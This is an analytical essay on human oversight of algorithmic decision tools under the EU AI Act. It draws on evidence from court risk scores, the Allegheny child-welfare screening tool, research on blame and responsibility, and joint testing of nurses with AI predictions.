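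*Automation bias in the AI Act*, a legal analysis, argues that the duty to keep overseers aware of automation bias is also hard to enforce, and that the Act's focus on providers doesn't adequately address design and context as causes of the bias. For example, a provider can put a warning on the screen but can't control how many cases an hour an employer gives each overseer. The caseload matters because time pressure may increase over-reliance, according to earlier research reviewed in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020).

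The Act has a stricter rule for systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other biometric data. At least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. The second check adds little if both people mistake the same resemblances for matches. EU or national law can waive the rule for policing, migration, border control and asylum if applying it would be disproportionate.

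The European Commission's *Article 26* requires deployers, the organisations that use the systems, to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to give them the support they need. Deployers must also monitor the system, suspend its use if they have reason to think it poses a serious risk, and keep its logs for at least six months. If the system helps to make decisions about people, deployers must tell those people that it is being used.

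These duties make it harder to appoint a token overseer with no power to object. But neither article requires anyone to measure how often overseers catch errors. Logs of recommendations and final decisions wouldn't be enough to measure this, because they don't record what the overseer thought before seeing the recommendation or which answer was right.

As of December 2026, neither article applies yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since 27 July, postponed both to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and to 2 August 2028 for the products in Annex I. Systems already on the market by then are exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. The regulation also weakened a separate duty concerning staff knowledge of AI. Organisations previously had to ensure a sufficient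 level of this knowledge, and now have to take measures to support its development.

### The case against relying on an overseer

Ben Green (2021) examined 41 policies that prescribe human oversight of government algorithms. He found that people generally can't do what the policies ask of them, and that the policies therefore give a false sense of security. Officials who believe that a person will catch the errors may adopt an algorithm they would otherwise have rejected as too unreliable or unfair. When something goes wrong, the agency and the vendor can blame the front-line worker who made the final decision.

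Green discusses the case of Eric Loomis, whom a Wisconsin court sentenced after seeing a risk score from the commercial tool COMPAS. In 2016 the state's supreme court allowed judges to use such scores, partly because judges have the discretion to disregard them. That reasoning works only if judges can tell when a score is misleading. Johannes Walter, an economics researcher quoted in IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs*, similarly complains that too many people see human oversight as a "panacea".

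Evidence from American courts supports Green's first point. Supporters of risk scores expected a large, lasting fall in the number of people jailed before trial. In the studies that De-Arteaga and colleagues review, the scores had no effect or a much smaller one than expected, largely because judges varied widely in how closely they followed them. In one study, the racial gap in incarceration grew after courts began using the scores. Judges in whiter counties followed the recommendations more often, and judges overrode low and moderate scores more often for Black defendants than for white ones.

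A small difference in override rates can create a gap between groups even when the recommendations have none. Suppose a tool recommends releasing 80 of 100 Black defendants and 80 of 100 white defendants. If judges override 30 per cent of these recommendations for Black defendants and 20 per cent for white defendants, they release 56 Black defendants and 64 white defendants. Some overrides might rest on relevant facts that the score left out, but the right to override doesn't ensure this.

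Judges may also catch errors in only one direction. De-Arteaga and colleagues describe a study in Maryland of recommended sentences that people had miscalculated. Judges tended to discount recommendations that were mistakenly too high, but for violent offences they were more likely to follow ones that were mistakenly too low. The study did not involve AI, but a judge who reads a number from a software tool faces the same problem.

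### Screeners who saw the wrong scores

The best evidence against Green's first point comes from a software fault. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, call workers decide whether a report of possible child abuse or neglect warrants an investigation. Since August 2016 they have used the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, which estimates the risk that each child will be removed from home or be the subject of another report, and converts each estimate into a score from 1 to 20. The worker sees the highest score for any child in the case.

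If any child scores 18 or more for removal from home, the screen shows "mandatory screen-in", and the worker needs a supervisor's approval to close the case without an investigation. Workers saw a score for 92.5 per cent of referrals.

The fault caused some database queries to return zeros, so the tool calculated some scores from wrong information. De-Arteaga and colleagues later recalculated the scores and compared them with those workers had seen. This let them study how experienced staff made real decisions when the advice was accidentally wrong, which experiments rarely allow. Workers were less likely to follow the tool when its score was wrong, even when they needed a supervisor's approval to override it.

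The workers had a good chance of noticing because they had heard the call and could look up the family's records. If those records showed several earlier investigations, for example, a low score should have looked odd. An overseer who sees only the score and the data behind it has much less information to check it against.

Workers also have reason to correct for the tool's design, which makes larger families more likely to receive the label. A score of 18 or more covers the top three of 20 equal bands, or about 15 per cent of the children in the data used to set the scale. If siblings' scores were independent, the chance that at least one of three children reached 18 would be 1 − 0.85³, or 39 per cent. Siblings' scores are surely related, so the true figure is lower, but it will still rise with the number of children. *Algorithmic Harms in Child Welfare* (2023) reports the criticism that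 combining scores in this way makes families "risky by association". It also summarises a study in which the tool's predicted decisions were racially biased and workers reduced the bias by overriding them, the opposite of what happened in the courts.

The Allegheny study doesn't prove that workers protected more children by following wrong scores less often. Most of the wrong scores were close to the right ones, so workers rarely faced a badly misleading score. The study also counted a score as wrong if it differed from what the tool should have shown, which is not the same as being wrong about the child. *The State of AI Ethics Report (October 2020)* (2020) adds that, after the tool arrived, a larger share of the families whom workers referred for investigation went on to receive services. It takes this as evidence that workers and the tool did better together than either would alone. But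 comparing the periods before and after the tool arrived can't show how the tool would have performed without workers.

Another reply to Green is that human review gives affected people someone to appeal to. A parent can tell an official that she has been mistaken for somebody else in the records, and the official can then correct the decision. This is less demanding than routine oversight because the official doesn't have to spot the error unaided. But it works only for people who know about the decision and have a reason to challenge it. A parent may contest an unnecessary investigation, while a child whose case the county wrongly closes is unlikely to appeal.

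Both replies narrow Green's argument but don't refute it. Some overseers can catch some errors, so the conclusion that people can't oversee algorithms is too strong. But the Allegheny workers had independent information and were free to use it, and a law that only requires a human overseer doesn't guarantee either condition. The county also learned how its workers respond to wrong scores only because of an accident after the tool was in use.

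### How blame changes decisions

Holding people responsible can improve their judgement. De-Arteaga and colleagues cite research in which social accountability reduced automation bias. Accountability works best when people can control what they are held responsible for.

*Don't blame me* (Faas, Uth and colleagues, 2026) examined how responsible people feel when a system restricts their choices. It used the drone experiment described earlier, in which participants could choose from one, two, four or six actions. After the last emergency, which always ended in a crash, participants rated their own responsibility and that of the AI system and its developer.

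Participants with a single option felt less responsible than those with two, four or six, who didn't differ clearly from each other. A second option was therefore enough to make people feel more responsible, even though none of their options could have prevented the crash. A designer could exploit this by adding a useless second option, which would leave the overseer with the blame but no real control. Faas and colleagues warn against such "pseudo-choices". Participants could also reject every action, but they did so in fewer than 2 per cent of decisions.

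People with one option felt less responsible, but that responsibility didn't clearly pass to anyone else. They rated the developer no more responsible than the other groups did. The paper is less clear about the AI system, since its summary reports no change but its results include a significant difference between the groups with one and six options. Restricting people's options made them more accurate only when they were left with one, which also made them feel less responsible. The drone was simulated and no one faced real consequences, so professionals might respond differently.

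In medicine, people expect the blame to fall on the clinician. *Avoiding the AI 'Off-Switch'* (Lawton, Porter and Habli, 2025) reports on a British project in which clinicians held mock consultations with actors playing patients. The clinicians used one of several forms of simulated AI support to make decisions such as whether to move a patient with diabetes to insulin. Clinicians and actors all agreed that the clinician would be liable whatever happened. The finding does not show how courts would rule, but clinicians act on what they expect.

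Lawton and colleagues call such a clinician a "liability sink" because the clinician absorbs liability for choices that developers and managers made earlier, much as a heat sink draws heat away from a machine part. The white paper's title refers to one possible response, switching the system off.

Blame can also push clinicians towards following the system. Suppose a doctor wants only to avoid blame in a yes/no decision, and thinks the advice is right with probability p. Let F be the blame for following wrong advice and O the blame for overriding right advice. Following exposes her to an expected blame of (1 − p)F and overriding to pO, so she will follow the advice whenever

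p > F / (F + O).

If both mistakes bring equal blame, she follows advice that she thinks is more than 50 per cent likely to be right, as she should. If her hospital blames her four times as much for overriding right advice, that threshold falls to 20 per cent, and she will follow advice that she thinks is 70 per cent likely to be wrong. If it blames her four times as much for following wrong advice, the threshold rises to 80 per cent, and she will reject advice that she thinks is 70 per cent likely to be right.

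Her judgement of the advice is the same in both cases, and only the penalties differ. An organisation can create this imbalance unintentionally. When Allegheny County required a supervisor's approval to close a high-scoring case, it made overriding the tool harder than following it. That may be reasonable if missing an abused child is much worse than an unnecessary investigation, but the extra caution should then reflect the harm to families, not the risk to the worker's career. The hospital could reduce the distortion by judging whether the doctor's reasons were good when she decided, rather than whether she agreed with the system.

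### Testing people and AI together

Green proposes requiring government agencies to justify an algorithm before adopting it. They would need evidence that the proposed human oversight works, including tests of people and the algorithm together. The public would then review and approve the plan. None of the policies he examined required such tests.

One method for doing this is Joint Activity Testing, which its developers describe in *How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* (AI Frontiers, 2025). Testers show people a range of difficult cases, including some with misleading AI output, and report results separately for good, mediocre and poor output.

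In their largest example, 450 nursing students and 12 licensed nurses each reviewed ten past intensive care cases and rated their concern about each patient from 1 to 10. Depending on the version, they had no AI support, a predicted probability that the patient would need emergency attention, annotations on the patient's vital signs, or both. Participants did 53 to 67 per cent better than without AI when the predictions were most accurate, and 96 to 120 per cent worse when they were most misleading. Adding annotations to the predictions made no significant difference.

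The score can fall by more than 100 per cent because it reflects how well participants distinguished emergencies from other cases. Suppose that without AI they give emergencies an average rating of 7 and other patients a 4, a gap of three points. A 60 per cent improvement widens the gap to 4.8 points. A 100 per cent fall closes it, and a 120 per cent fall means they rate the other patients as slightly more worrying than the emergencies.

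Testing the AI system or the nurses alone would have missed this. The system performed poorly on some cases that nurses found easy, so the separate results suggested that nurses would correct its errors. But nurses misjudged those cases when they saw the system's misleading predictions. The developers' further analysis suggests that participants were still trying but couldn't reliably tell good predictions from bad ones.

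An average would also have hidden the problem. If the system gave its best kind of prediction in 90 per cent of cases and its most misleading kind in the rest, the published figures imply an average improvement of about 43 per cent. A hospital that saw only this average would not know that in one case in ten its nurses could no longer recognise an emergency. The average would be negative only if good predictions made up less than about 59 to 69 per cent of cases. Real predictions would fall between the two extremes, so these figures are only a rough guide.

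There is reason to be cautious about the test, because nearly all the participants were students and the people describing the results developed the method. But asking users whether a system helps them is not a good substitute for a test. AI Frontiers also cites a 2025 study in which software developers took 19 per cent longer with the AI tools of the time, yet believed they had been 20 per cent faster.

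Testers need to include misleading output deliberately because good systems rarely produce it. If a system is wrong in 1 per cent of cases, a random sample of 1,000 contains about ten errors. If overseers catch five of them, their true detection rate could be from 19 to 81 per cent. If they catch 50 out of 100 errors, the range narrows to between 40 and 60 per cent. But people who meet many errors may become more suspicious than they would be at work, much as radiologists flagged more mammograms when half of them showed cancer. Testers can reduce this effect by spreading the errors among many ordinary cases, but that makes the test longer.

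The developers of Joint Activity Testing acknowledge that it is slower and more expensive than testing an AI system alone, and that it takes expertise, but they don't estimate the cost. The 462 participants made 4,620 assessments. If each took five minutes, which is only a guess, the total was 385 hours. Software could run through the same ten cases in moments. Organisations could save money by using joint tests to predict the results of several protocols, as Agarwal and colleagues did, and then testing only the most promising ones.

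A test before deployment can't show how effort and skill will change after years of use, so an organisation would have to repeat the test. The developers also warn against treating each failure as a fault to patch, because no test covers every situation and a patch can introduce new problems. They would rather help people recognise and recover from errors that nobody foresaw.

EU law leaves room for such tests. Providers that follow the official technical standards are presumed to comply with the corresponding parts of the AI Act. According to the European Parliament's briefing *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026), only one of the standards for high-risk systems, on quality management, had appeared by then. The unfinished standards could require providers to show, in tests that include misleading output, that overseers catch errors often enough for their oversight to count as effective.
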